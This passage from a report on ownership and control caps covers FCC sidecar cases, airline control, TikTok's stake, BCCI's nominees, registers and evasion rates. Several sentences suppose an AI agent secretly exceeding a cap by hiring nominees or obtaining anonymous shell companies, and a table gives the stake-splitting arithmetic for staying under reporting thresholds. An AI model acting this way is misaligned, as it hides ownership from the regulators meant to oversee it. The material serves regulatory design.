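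The FCC's second argument relied on its rule on loans. According to *FCC Issues $1.8 Million Penalty Against Nexstar and Mission; Orders Station Divestiture*, a summary by the law firm Lerman Senter, Nexstar had guaranteed Mission's senior debt, which was secured together with Nexstar's own, and this guarantee gave Nexstar an interest that counted as ownership. The rule on supplying programmes would not have been enough, because Nexstar had no other station in New York.

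The FCC proposed fining Nexstar and Mission $612,395 each for the transfer of control, and Nexstar another $612,395 for breaking the national cap. That was the maximum allowed, as Communications Daily (2024) reported, and the first fine the FCC had ever proposed for a breach of the cap. Nexstar's proposed fines totalled about $1.2 million, a little over two hours of its 2023 revenue. The order to give up WPIX mattered more. Mission could sell the station to a buyer with no ties to Nexstar, or Nexstar could buy it and sell other stations to get back under the cap, according to TV Tech's *FCC Fines Nexstar, Mission Broadcasting for Station Ownership Violations in WPIX Investigation*.

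Both companies objected that the FCC had known about the arrangement from the start. Mission Broadcasting (2024) pointed out that the full commission had voted to grant the licence in December 2020, and its president called the decision "revisionist history". According to the news site The Desk, Nexstar said the FCC had reviewed its services agreement and its option in 2020 and could not punish it under standards announced later.

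This objection is partly persuasive against the loan argument, since a guarantee that counts as ownership in 2024 presumably also counted as ownership in 2020. It is weaker against the finding of control, because in 2020 the FCC approved documents under which Mission would run the station, and that approval did not cover Nexstar running it. Comcast, a cable company that pays stations for the right to carry them, thanked the FCC for "ending the fiction that the station was ever independent".

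Nexstar had told investors all along in its annual reports that it had a controlling financial interest in Mission, while the FCC treated Mission as a separate owner. US accounting rules require a company to combine another company's results with its own if it has power over the other's most important activities and a large interest in its gains or losses, even if it owns no shares in it. Nexstar included Mission's results on this basis, citing its service agreements, its guarantee of Mission's debt, its power over advertising budgets and sales staff, and its options to buy the stations. Sinclair did the same with Cunningham.

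The accounting test would catch many of the arrangements in this section. For an AI agent, it would need the same change as the beneficial ownership test, because an agent that runs a company without sharing in its profits meets only the half of the test about power.

The FCC said its decision was limited to Nexstar, Mission and WPIX. Charles Naftalin, a lawyer quoted in Communications Daily, still expected it to worry any broadcaster with a sidecar. A month later, FCC staff attached conditions to Mission's purchase of a Detroit station. Their order relied on precedents for restricting a transfer that would frustrate the purpose of the FCC's rules, even if it broke none of them.

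### The Tegna merger and the repeal of the cap

Nexstar agreed in August 2025 to buy Tegna, which had 64 full-power television stations. Nexstar was already at the limit of 39 percent of households, according to a petition against the deal by Turner, Wood and colleagues (2025), from the campaign group Free Press and a communications workers' union. With Tegna, it would reach 54.5 percent even after the UHF discount.

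FCC staff approved the merger on 19 March 2026 by waiving the cap. Their order, *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026), argues that the cap was partly meant to protect local stations from the big national networks, and a larger Nexstar could bargain with those networks on more equal terms. Nexstar promised to sell six stations, produce more local news and temporarily extend its existing prices for pay-TV companies. One cable company had asked the FCC to enforce its rules on sidecars as part of any approval, but the staff imposed none of the conditions that objectors proposed.

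The order also stresses that Nexstar would own 259 stations, less than 15 percent of the country's full-power stations. This is true, but a count of stations can mislead because stations in large cities reach far more people than stations in small cities. A company can own 15 percent of the stations and reach more than half the households. The FCC added a limit on reach in 1985 for this reason.

In a statement the FCC published, one commissioner objected that the staff are not allowed to decide new questions and that the commissioners had never settled whether they could change the cap. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the opponents' appeals in July, according to *D.C. Appeals Court Sides With FCC, Dismisses Nexstar-TEGNA Approval Appeal* (Jacobson, 2026).

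The merger ran into more trouble under antitrust law, which has no fixed cap. After the companies completed the deal, a federal judge in California ordered Nexstar to stop combining the businesses, in a case brought by the satellite broadcaster DirecTV and eight states. Tegna has to remain a separate unit with its own management until the case is decided (Paul, Weiss, *Federal Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Preventing Nexstar-TEGNA Merger Integration*). Nexstar then put three of its officials on Tegna's board without telling the court. On 6 August the judge ruled that this violated the order (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*) and that Nexstar's executives and other people affiliated with it may not serve as Tegna directors (Law360, *Nexstar Execs Can't Be On Tegna Board, Judge Clarifies*).

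Nexstar owns Tegna but is not allowed to run it, the reverse of its position at WPIX. A regulator could use a similar order against an AI agent that went over a cap, taking away the agent's authority over a company at once and deciding later what should happen to the assets.

On the day of the judge's ruling, the FCC repealed the national cap and replaced it with a review of each deal. In the draft order, the FCC calls the cap a "blunt tool" and argues that reach is a poor measure of a company's bargaining power or financial strength. It also points out that networks can now stream to viewers, so they depend less on local stations. A merger above 39 percent still needs the FCC's approval, but the companies no longer have to show why they deserve an exception.

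Whether the FCC had the power to do this depends on how Congress set the limit. In the 2004 law, Congress told the FCC to "modify its rules" to set the limit at 39 percent, and the FCC argues that it can modify them again. It relies on a 2002 ruling about the earlier 35 percent limit, in which a federal appeals court said Congress had only chosen a starting point and could have put the number in the statute if it wanted the limit to be permanent. Gomez (2026) replies in her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, that Congress set the cap and "only Congress can change it".

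The 2002 ruling helps the FCC, especially because Congress used the same wording two years later. But the 2004 law also gave companies that went over 39 percent two years to get back under it, and excluded them from a procedure by which the FCC can decline to enforce parts of the law. Both provisions would seem to serve little purpose if the FCC could abolish the limit whenever it liked.

Both disputes were still in the courts at the start of December 2026. Unions and nonprofits had asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to suspend the repeal while it considers their challenge (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). Cable and pay-TV groups had brought similar challenges in Washington (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*). On 17 November, the Ninth Circuit also heard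 arguments about the order that keeps Tegna separate, in a case thirteen states had joined by then (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). The trial is due to begin in early July 2027 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*).

### Who controls an airline

Airline law combines fixed numbers with a judgment on the facts, and a company has to pass both before it can fly. To count as a US citizen, an airline must meet four conditions:

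- It is organised under US law.
- Its president and at least two-thirds of its directors and other managing officers are US citizens.
- US citizens own or control at least 75 percent of the voting interest.
- It is under the "actual control" of US citizens.

Congress added the last condition to the statute only in 2003, but regulators had already applied it for decades because the 75 percent rule covers only votes. In 1989, for example, the Dutch airline KLM helped finance a takeover of Northwest Airlines and got more than half of the equity but only about 5 percent of the votes. The Department of Transportation made KLM agree to cut its equity to 25 percent. Two years later, the department relaxed its policy and allowed foreigners to hold up to 49 percent of an airline's equity, as long as they stayed within the limit on votes.

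Contracts have been harder to judge. The cargo airline Astar earned about 90 percent of its revenue from DHL, which belonged to the German postal company. Two American competitors, UPS and FedEx, argued that this gave DHL control of Astar. The Department ruled in 2004 that Astar was a US citizen. In banking, regulators would presume that any investor with 5 percent of the votes and a business tie that large had control.

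### What Virgin America had to change

In December 2005, Virgin America applied for permission to fly. The airline was designed to meet, on paper, every numerical requirement in the statute. Two American investment funds were to have 75 percent of the votes, and the British company Virgin Group the other 25 percent. Most of the directors and the chief executive, Fred Reid, were American.

The Department tentatively rejected the application in December 2006. It doubted that the 75 percent was fully American, since the funds had foreign investors of their own. But its main objection was that Virgin Group had created the airline and still had too many ways to influence it:

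- **Money.** Virgin had supplied much of the early funding, partly as loans, so the airline depended on a foreign shareholder that was also its creditor.
- **The brand.** The airline used the Virgin name under a licence that gave Virgin a say in how it ran its business.
- **Appointments.** Virgin had hired Reid before the American funds invested. He was a citizen, but the Department thought he might owe his loyalty to the company that had chosen him.
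- **Vetoes.** Virgin could choose directors and block some important decisions.

The airline returned to the Department in January 2007 with a new structure. An independent American trustee would hold Virgin's shares in trust and vote them. Virgin would choose fewer directors and give up many of its vetoes. The airline also changed its financing to rely less on Virgin, and rewrote the brand licence to give itself more freedom. It offered to replace Reid, and the Department accepted. The Department gave final approval in May, and the first flights took off in August. Reid left at the end of the year.

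Competitors, who had an obvious interest in keeping a new airline out, opposed the application from the beginning. The Department had proposed letting foreigners control more of an airline's commercial decisions, but withdrew the plan under pressure from Congress three weeks before it rejected Virgin America. The outcome of a test without numerical thresholds usually depends on who applies it, and a more relaxed Department might well have approved the same documents.

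Even so, the changes appear to have been substantive. The Department removed the foreign shareholder's other ties one at a time and left its 25 percent stake alone. The shareholder has less power when a trustee votes its shares or someone else appoints the chief executive.

In 2009 Alaska Airlines asked the Department to investigate Virgin America again, after reports that the American funds were using a right to sell their stakes back to Virgin. The Department cleared the airline a second time in January 2010, after a further change in its ownership. A right to sell is easy to overlook because it gives Virgin no power at first. But an investor who can sell the shares back has less at stake in the airline's performance, and so less reason to oppose Virgin.

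Alaska bought Virgin America in 2016 and stopped using the name, but English courts ruled that the brand licence still required Alaska to pay Virgin at least $8 million a year until 2039.

### TikTok and the 20 percent line

The 2024 law on TikTok tried to address control through contracts in advance. It barred US app stores and hosting companies from supporting the video app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control. An app counts as controlled by a foreign adversary if people or companies based in a country such as China own at least 20 percent of the company behind it, directly or indirectly. It also counts if that company is subject to their "direction or control", regardless of how much of it they own.

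A sale also had to end any operational relationship between the US business and ByteDance, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". The algorithm determines which videos each user sees, and Congress worried that the Chinese government could use it to influence Americans.

A joint venture took over TikTok's US user data and algorithm in January 2026. ByteDance reportedly has 19.9 percent of it, just below the 20 percent threshold. The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX have 15 percent each, and other investors have the remaining 35.1 percent. ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the venture. It also kept businesses connected to the US app, such as advertising and online shopping.

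Supporters of the deal say that the licence gives ByteDance no way to decide what Americans see. On this view, ByteDance is like a company that has sold a copy of its software. The venture, run by a majority-American board, is to retrain the algorithm on US users' data, and Oracle is to host and inspect it. President Trump determined in September 2025 that the plan met the law's requirements, a decision the law leaves to the president.

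Critics say the law forbids cooperation on the algorithm, and that a licence is a form of cooperation. ByteDance's engineers know the system best, so the venture may need them for updates and repairs. Retraining might also leave some of the original system's tendencies in place, in ways that are hard to detect. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives committee on China, warned before the deal closed that a licence could leave ByteDance with influence.

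ByteDance's influence over the venture depends largely on terms that the companies did not publish when they announced it. If ByteDance handed over a complete copy that the venture can change and keep forever, its influence should fade as the two versions diverge. If ByteDance provides regular updates or can end the licence, it can put pressure on the venture without giving it instructions. The president's approval does not show which arrangement applies.

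The 19.9 percent stake is even less informative, because the investors set it just below the statute's 20 percent threshold. The Federal Reserve presumes that an investor with that share of a bank's votes controls the bank if their business dealings exceed 2 percent of the bank's revenue. A licence for TikTok's central technology would probably be worth more than 2 percent of TikTok's revenue.

A company that runs on a rented AI model would raise the same problem. A developer that can change the model or cut off access has some power over the company, even if it owns no shares and never looks at the accounts. Whoever drafts a cap would have to decide whether to count that power as the agent's, the developer's or both.

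### How long each tie took to count

The gap between a company's first use of a tie and a regulator's decision to count it varied enormously.

| Tie | First use or proposal | When it counted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a station's programmes | Sinclair in Pittsburgh, 1991 | 1999 | 8 years |
| Selling a television station's advertising | FCC proposed counting it in 2004 | 2014, then dropped in 2017 | 10 years from the proposal |
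| Nexstar's guarantee and services at WPIX | December 2020 | March 2024 | 3 years and 3 months |
| Virgin's loans, brand licence and appointments | Application in December 2005 | December 2006 | 1 year, before any flights |
| Cooperation on TikTok's algorithm | Joint venture in January 2026 | April 2024, in the statute | None, but the president approved the licence |

A court struck down the advertising rule in 2016. The FCC adopted it again that summer, then dropped it the next year under new leadership. The same court revived it in 2019, but that revival ended in 2021, when the Supreme Court sided with the FCC. Companies that waited did better than those that restructured to comply.

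The FCC sometimes delayed even when it knew about an arrangement. It had the WPIX documents in 2020, and Sinclair's arrangement in Pittsburgh was public knowledge. Those stations were already on the air, so the broadcasters benefited from every month the FCC took to decide. Virgin America, by contrast, could not sell tickets until the Department was satisfied, and it produced a new structure within weeks of being turned down.

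Virgin America waited 17 months for approval in advance, and travellers had one airline fewer to choose from during that time. Requiring such approval would also be unworkable for an AI agent that signs hundreds of small contracts a day. A regulator could require approval only for the few arrangements that let an agent run a company, such as a management contract or sole control of the company's bank account, and make the agent's operator report them before the agent starts work.

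## Nominees, ownership registers and how often the tests are evaded

Every test described so far depends on people truthfully reporting facts such as who holds the shares, who has agreed to act together and who signed which contract. A nominee makes one of these reports false, so a regulator can apply the test correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Suppose Anna secretly pays Ben to hold 30 percent of a company for her. A regulator who traces the shares will find only Ben. Rules that add up relatives' holdings won't help, because the two aren't related. The SEC's definition of a beneficial owner covers Anna, since she can tell Ben how to vote, but nobody can apply it to her without knowing about their agreement.

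Using a nominee is often lawful, as when a broker holds a client's shares. It becomes concealment when the law requires a company to name the real owner and the company names the nominee instead.

Anna also takes a risk, because Ben is the legal owner and could sell the shares and keep the money. Hidden owners therefore usually want something in writing, such as a power of attorney or a signed transfer form with the buyer's name left blank. Those papers are also the best evidence against the hidden owners, so the owners keep them where regulators can't look.

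Everything an AI agent controls is always in someone else's name, so that alone could not be grounds for suspicion under a cap. The cap would have to require the people and companies on record to declare which agent makes the decisions.

### How BCCI secretly bought a Washington bank

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded in 1972, eventually operated in 69 countries. No national supervisor had the authority to examine all of it, according to *Initial Assessment of Certain BCCI Activities in the U.S.* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. BCCI wanted an American bank but believed the Federal Reserve would not let it buy one. *BCCI in the United States*, a chapter of a 1992 Senate report, concludes that regulators would have stopped BCCI if it had not used nominees.

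Its target was Financial General Bankshares, a Washington company that owned banks in several states. According to the Federal Reserve (1991), BCCI bought almost 20 percent of the company between December 1977 and February 1978 in the names of four clients, each with slightly less than 5 percent. In January 1978 a BCCI officer told Abedi that each stake had to stay below 5 percent and added, "we want two other names immediately".

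This attempt failed within months. Financial General's managers opposed the takeover and sued in February, and the SEC sued in March. The buyers settled with the SEC without admitting anything. In April a court found that BCCI and its clients had probably broken section 13(d) by acting as an undisclosed group, and required them to reverse their open-market purchases before buying any more shares.

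The investors tried again through a new company, Credit and Commerce American Holdings (CCAH). The Federal Reserve dismissed their first application in 1979 because Maryland law prohibited hostile takeovers of banks there. In 1980 Financial General's managers agreed to a higher price and dropped their opposition.

The second application stated that the investors would use their own money, and that BCCI owned no shares and would not lend them any of the purchase price. Robert Altman, one of their lawyers, wrote that none of the shares were "held as an unidentified agent for another individual or organization". At a hearing in April 1981 the largest investor, the Saudi businessman Kamal Adham, said that each of them "will not accept in any way to be a cover for somebody else". The Federal Reserve approved the purchase that August. CCAH completed it in April 1982 and renamed the acquired company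 First American.

BCCI had lent several of the investors the money under side agreements that they did not have to repay it. The investors signed blank transfer forms and let BCCI vote and sell the shares. BCCI kept any profit, covered any loss and paid them a fee. In December 1982, for example, BCCI bought 15,050 of Adham's 19,050 shares for $27.1 million, left them in his name and recorded the price as a loan to him. BCCI controlled at least 25 percent of CCAH from the start and about 60 percent by July 1991.

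This would have been an easy case under almost any of the tests, because BCCI controlled the votes, could sell the shares, and took the gains and losses. The Federal Reserve lacked only the documents to prove it, which were in BCCI's offices abroad.

Whether the Federal Reserve should have refused anyway is disputed. Three of its officials, Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor, defended the approval to Congress in 1991 in testimony published as *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI*. The Federal Reserve had obtained financial statements showing that the investors could afford the shares. It had also asked the State Department, the Commerce Department and the CIA about the investors and learned nothing adverse. The officials argued that the law did not allow a refusal based on suspicion.

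*The Regulators*, another chapter of the Senate report, accepts that proof was almost impossible to get at the time, but finds that the investors' accounts of how they came to invest were implausible and contradictory enough to justify a refusal. It also reports that another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, knew BCCI had used nominees elsewhere and failed to pass this on.

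The Senate's criticism seems fair. Evidence that Adham could afford the shares did not show that he had paid for them. The Federal Reserve also let BCCI act as the investors' adviser, so BCCI's constant involvement had an innocent explanation.

In December 1988, two months after a Florida grand jury indicted BCCI for laundering drug money, a tax investigator told the Federal Reserve that a BCCI employee had said BCCI owned First American. The Federal Reserve reviewed the banks' dealings with each other and found nothing to contradict BCCI's denials. The breakthrough came when the office of Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, learned that BCCI had made huge loans secured by CCAH shares. BCCI's auditor found the nominee agreements in files in Abu Dhabi in November 1990, more than eight and a half years after the purchase.

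Regulators in several countries began closing BCCI in July 1991, and the Federal Reserve sought a $200 million penalty that month. In a plea agreement that December, BCCI's liquidators acknowledged that the bank had secretly acquired control of First American. Altman and his senior partner Clark Clifford, a former defense secretary who had become First American's chairman, said BCCI had deceived them too. A jury acquitted Altman in 1993, and both men settled with the Federal Reserve in 1998 without admitting its allegations.

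The first set of nominees was exposed after a few months because the company they were buying had a reason to sue. The second stayed hidden until BCCI's loans went bad. A hidden owner with sounder finances and a cooperative target might never have been caught.

### The arithmetic of splitting

In 1978 BCCI used nominees to divide one stake into four pieces, each too small to report. The number of pieces a hidden owner needs depends on the reporting threshold. If a company must name anyone who holds 25 percent or more, it will name at most four people, and none if five people hold 20 percent each.

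The table shows the smallest number of equal stakes that would all stay below each threshold. A hidden owner who only wants to win votes needs fewer stakes than this.

| Rule names anyone with at least | Holders needed to hide 100% | Holders needed to hide 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 5 | 3 |
| 15% | 7 | 4 |
| 10% | 11 | 6 |
| 5% | 21 | 11 |

A lower threshold makes hiding ownership more expensive, and each extra nominee might reveal the arrangement or steal the shares. But lowering the threshold from 25 percent to 10 only raises the number of nominees needed from five to eleven. An AI agent that could recruit and pay people online might not find it much harder to use eleven than five.

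Five friends who each put in their own money can lawfully own 20 percent of a company each. If all five are holding the shares for Anna, she owns the whole company, and a 25 percent rule requires the company to name her. The company could submit the same form in either case, so the regulator has to find out where the money came from.

### Ownership registers in the United States

Many governments now require companies to name their beneficial owners in a central register. In 2021 the US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to give the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) the name of anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the company or had substantial control over it. The Act did not count nominees as owners, so a company had to name the person behind the nominee. The database was open to law enforcement but not to the public.

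Companies began reporting their beneficial owners to FinCEN in January 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. It will also delete the information it holds about US persons, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The rule took effect on 14 August, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States still have to report their foreign owners, but not their American ones, so a foreigner can stay off the register by forming a company in Delaware instead.

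The Treasury says the change relieves millions of law-abiding business owners of a burden without harming national security. Twenty-one attorneys general sued on 27 October. They say the rule exempts 99.9 percent of businesses and that FinCEN plans to finish deleting the data by February 2027 (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule*, 2026). The exemption remains in force during the case, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has started deleting the data (Sidley, *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*).

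Deleting the data is harder to defend than the exemption. Companies have already supplied it, and if the states win after FinCEN has erased it, those companies may have to supply it again.

The exemption does not affect banks' separate duty to identify the owners of their business customers. The eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* requires a bank to identify everyone who owns 25 percent or more of the customer, plus one individual who manages it. If five people each owned 20 percent of a company, the bank would get only one name, possibly that of a hired manager. A company run by an AI agent would have to name a human, however little that person did.

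The bank can rely on what the customer tells it unless it knows of a reason to doubt it. If a trust owns the 25 percent, the trustee counts as the owner, so the bank may never learn who benefits from the trust.

In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to repeat the ownership check each time an existing customer opens another account, unless they have reason to doubt the earlier answers or their own risk procedures require it. On 17 November it proposed making this permanent. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026), the proposal would also confirm that banks may ask for more information about owners and specify what they must collect about each one. The law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) links the changes partly to immigration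 status. The FDIC (2026) welcomed the proposal, which is open for comment for 60 days after publication.

These records stay with each bank. A regulator who wanted to add up everything one person owned, or everything one AI agent ran, would have to ask every bank in the country.

### The British and European registers

Since 2016, the United Kingdom has had a free public register of who owns or controls companies. Companies must name anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or significant influence or control. The registrar, Companies House, had little power to question what companies filed until March 2024, when it gained powers to query and reject suspicious information.

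Identity checks became compulsory on 18 November 2025. New directors and owners have to prove who they are, either online or through an authorised firm such as an accountant. People already on the register had a one-year transition period. Companies House expected six to seven million people to need verification.

Identity checks should end the use of invented people and stolen names. They do much less about nominees. If Ben holds shares for Anna, he can prove his own identity, and his passport won't show that the shares are hers.

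The European Union requires each member state to keep an ownership register. The public could search these registers until November 2022, when the EU's highest court ruled that open access violated owners' privacy. Under laws adopted in 2024, journalists and campaigners who investigate money laundering can still get access.

Most of the new EU rules apply from July 2027. The threshold will change from more than 25 percent to 25 percent or more, so the four siblings who each own exactly a quarter will all have to appear in the register. The European Commission will be able to lower the threshold to 15 percent for riskier kinds of company. Nominee shareholders and directors will have to disclose whom they act for, and registrars will be able to inspect a company's premises. Inspection is the most promising of these changes, because it gives officials a chance of finding the paperwork that a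 hidden owner needs.

### Structuring, lateness and concealment

People use the word "evasion" for three kinds of conduct that differ in how serious they are and how easily anyone can count them.

| Conduct | Example | What researchers can count |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful structuring | Five independent investors take 20 percent each, or a fund buys swaps instead of shares | Holdings just below a threshold, if someone records them |
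| Late filing | By the SEC's account, the report on Musk's Twitter stake came 11 days late | Days between the deadline and the report |
| Concealment | BCCI's nominees | Only the cases that somebody uncovers |

An arrangement can move from one row of the table to another. For example, a broadcaster may run a television station under a contract it thinks is lawful, and the FCC may decide years later that the broadcaster has taken control of the station.

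### Posing as customers

The best-known attempt to measure concealment tested corporate service providers, which set up companies for clients. International standards require providers to identify those clients. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012), in *Global Shell Games*, describe sending more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries to ask for anonymous companies. Sharman explains in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014) that they wrote as 21 invented customers. Some seemed harmless, while others had the profile of a corrupt official or someone financing terrorism.

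IFC Review's *Global Shell Games* reports that 48 percent of the replies did not ask for certified identity documents, and 22 percent did not ask for any identity documents. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules did not make providers more likely to follow them, and offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

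The researchers also estimated how many providers a customer would have to approach, on average, to find one that offered a company without asking for documents. This is more useful than the share of replies that asked for no documents, because many providers never answer. If half of them replied, for instance, and 22 percent of the replies asked for no documents, 11 percent of approaches would succeed and a customer would need to send about nine emails.

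*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries. The researchers randomly varied whether an email mentioned international law, penalties, proper conduct or none of these. Again, firms in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) complied less than firms in developing countries. The random assignment of messages makes the study good evidence about how they affect a provider, but weaker evidence about why countries differ, because firms were not randomly assigned to countries.

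These experiments measured how easy it was to get an anonymous company by email, but they can't show how many people wanted one or what those people would have done with it. Some providers might have asked for documents before completing a sale.

The results are unusually relevant to AI agents, which can write hundreds of emails and have no passport. But the figures come from work that began in 2011, and rules have changed since. The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, bringing the total to more than 12,000 requests. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) compared the two rounds with a record of how each country's rules had changed, which is a much better test of whether a rule affects what providers do.

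### Odd entries in the British registers

Because the British register is public, outsiders can search it for entries that look wrong. The campaign group Global Witness did this in *The Companies We Keep* (2018), when the register covered roughly 4 million companies. More than 335,000 companies declared that they had no beneficial owner. More than 4,000 of the owners on the register were under the age of two, including one who had not been born yet. The register listed five people as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them.

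The 335,000 companies can't all be evaders, since a company with five equal and independent owners may truthfully report that none is above the threshold. Some of the babies listed as owners are probably adults whose birth dates were mistyped. The figures are strong evidence that nobody was checking the entries. They are weak evidence of how many owners were hiding, partly because a careful hidden owner would have named a plausible adult and would not appear in these counts.

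Britain has a second register for foreign companies that own land. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), Arun Advani, Cesar Poux and colleagues matched this register to property records, covering about 152,000 properties held through overseas shell companies. For 71 percent of those properties, essential information about the owners was missing or not public.

The researchers attributed most of the gaps to the design of the law rather than to evasion. Many owners, for example, used trusts, whose details the government collected but did not publish. The study therefore supports a claim about how much the public could see, but the 71 percent is not the share of owners who broke the law.

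### Stakes just below the line

If investors arrange their holdings to avoid a threshold, there should be unusually many stakes just below it. For a 5 percent threshold, a researcher could count the stakes in narrow bands, such as 4.6 to 4.7 percent, and use the bands further from 5 percent to estimate how many to expect just below it. If the estimate were 100 stakes between 4.9 and 5 percent and there were 160, about 60 investors would seem to have stayed below the threshold on purpose.

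Nobody seems to have published a convincing estimate of this kind for the 5 percent line in US securities law or the 25 percent line in ownership registers. This is partly because the records often start at the threshold. An investor with 4.9 percent doesn't file a Schedule 13D, and the British register puts owners in broad bands that begin above 25 percent. Large US fund managers do report most of their shareholdings every quarter, whatever the percentage, so researchers could run a test on those holdings.

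Even a clear cluster of stakes just below a legal threshold would mostly reflect lawful behavior. ByteDance's 19.9 percent stake in the TikTok venture, for example, is just below a threshold and publicly known. BCCI's four clients would have added only four stakes to the cluster, with nothing to show that they were connected.

### Late reports to the SEC

Late filing is easier to measure. Each Schedule 13D gives the date of the event that required it, so anyone can work out how long the investor took to file. But the investor supplies that date, and investors who never file don't appear in the data.

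The SEC sometimes brings cases over late reports in batches. In September 2014 it charged 34 people and companies over late reports of shareholdings and insiders' trades, and in September 2023 it charged 11. In September 2024 it announced settlements with 23, with penalties of $10,000 to $200,000 for individuals and $40,000 to $750,000 for companies.

These numbers support the claim that some investors file late and that the SEC can find late filings with a computer search. They can't establish a trend, because all three batches came in September, the last month of the SEC's financial year, and investors presumably file late in other months too.

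### Thailand's search for nominee shareholders

Some of the largest recent figures on nominee ownership come from Thailand. Thai law bars foreigners from many kinds of business and treats a company as foreign if foreigners own at least half of it. Foreigners generally can't own land either. A foreign investor can get around both rules by having Thai nominees hold 51 percent of a company.

In September 2026 Thai officials were investigating about 36,000 firms with foreign links (Tomas, *Thailand Property Probe Targets 36,000 Foreign-Linked Firms*, 2026). In October the prime minister ordered action against 1,397 entities suspected of holding land through nominees (Thailand Business News, *Thai PM Orders Nationwide Crackdown on Illegal Nominee Land Holdings*, 2026). The government has also screened 16,504 companies involving naturalised Thai citizens and rated 1,932 of them "high risk" (Rattanarojmongkol,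 *Weekly Insight #47*, 2026).

The last pair of numbers means that a computer system found 11.7 percent of the companies suspicious, in a group that officials chose because they already suspected it. We can't convert that share into a rate of evasion without knowing how many of the 1,932 turn out to have nominees and how many nominees the system missed. The 36,000 is an even worse measure of evasion, because having foreign links is legal.

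Convictions are better evidence, but there are far fewer of them. On 18 November a Bangkok court convicted the Chinese director and three Thai shareholders of China Railway No. 10 (Thailand) in a nominee case. The director received three years in prison and the shareholders up to four years and nine months, and they can appeal. The company came under investigation after a Bangkok tower it was helping to build collapsed in an earthquake in March 2025. Investigators looked closely at who owned the company only after something else had gone wrong, as with BCCI's bad loans.

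Thai officials now try to find nominees earlier by asking who paid for the shares. They use bank statements to screen high-risk shareholders, according to Prachatai's *'กรมพัฒนาธุรกิจการค้า' จับมือ 'กอ.รมน.' สกัดนอมินี-ทุนเทา* (2026). Thailand Business News' *Thailand Tightens Foreign Ownership Oversight While Opening Key Service Sectors* (2026) describes tighter checks on shareholders' funding and on who actually runs the business. Who paid is the right question to ask, and payments revealed the foreign owner in the Philippine mining case. Checking bank statements will expose a driver who supposedly paid millions for shares, but it would not have exposed Adham, who was rich enough to have bought his shares himself.

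### Why nobody knows the overall rate

An evasion rate is the number of evaders divided by the number of people the rule covers. Nobody knows how many people evade a rule through concealment. If investigators uncover 100 nominees, there may have been 200 or 20,000. If they double their staff and uncover 200 the next year, evasion may have stayed the same or even fallen.

Comparing two separate investigations can sometimes help estimate how many hidden owners there are. Suppose a tax office finds 100 hidden owners, a bank regulator finds 50, and 10 people are on both lists. The tax office has found a fifth of the regulator's cases. If it is equally good at finding other hidden owners, its 100 cases are a fifth of them all, so the total is about 500. But this assumes that the two searches are independent and that all hidden owners are equally easy to find. The best-hidden owners are probably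 missing from both lists, which would make 500 too low.

Tax authorities have a better way to measure ordinary tax evasion: they audit a random sample of taxpayers instead of only the suspicious ones. No ownership register seems to do this on a large scale. Random audits would give a minimum estimate of the rate of false entries, and would distinguish a rise in evasion from a rise in enforcement. They would still miss an owner like BCCI, whose nominees were willing to lie at a hearing and whose papers were in another country.

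Random audits might work better for AI agents if operators had to keep complete logs of the agents' messages and payments, because an agent has to contact and pay any nominee it hires. A regulator could also copy the shell-company experiment by having its own agents try to place assets in other people's names. The share of banks and service providers that agreed would show how easy a cap was to evade, even if nobody knew how many agents were evading it.

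## Companies run by AI agents: what the bills and proposals would limit

An AI agent would have less need for nominees if it could run a company openly. At Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, an AI agent called Luna already chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Several proposals from 2026 would go further and create companies whose legally recognised manager is an AI agent. Anyone designing a cap would want to know who has to own such a company, whom the records name, and whether anything limits what the company may hold.

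### What existing company law might allow

Arbel and colleagues note that a Delaware corporation must have human directors, so software can't sit on its board. An LLC is more flexible because its operating agreement can settle almost everything about how it makes decisions.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has described how software could control an LLC. Someone forms the LLC and signs an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular program decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving no members to overrule the program. The program isn't a legal person, but the LLC is, so the LLC can own property and make contracts.

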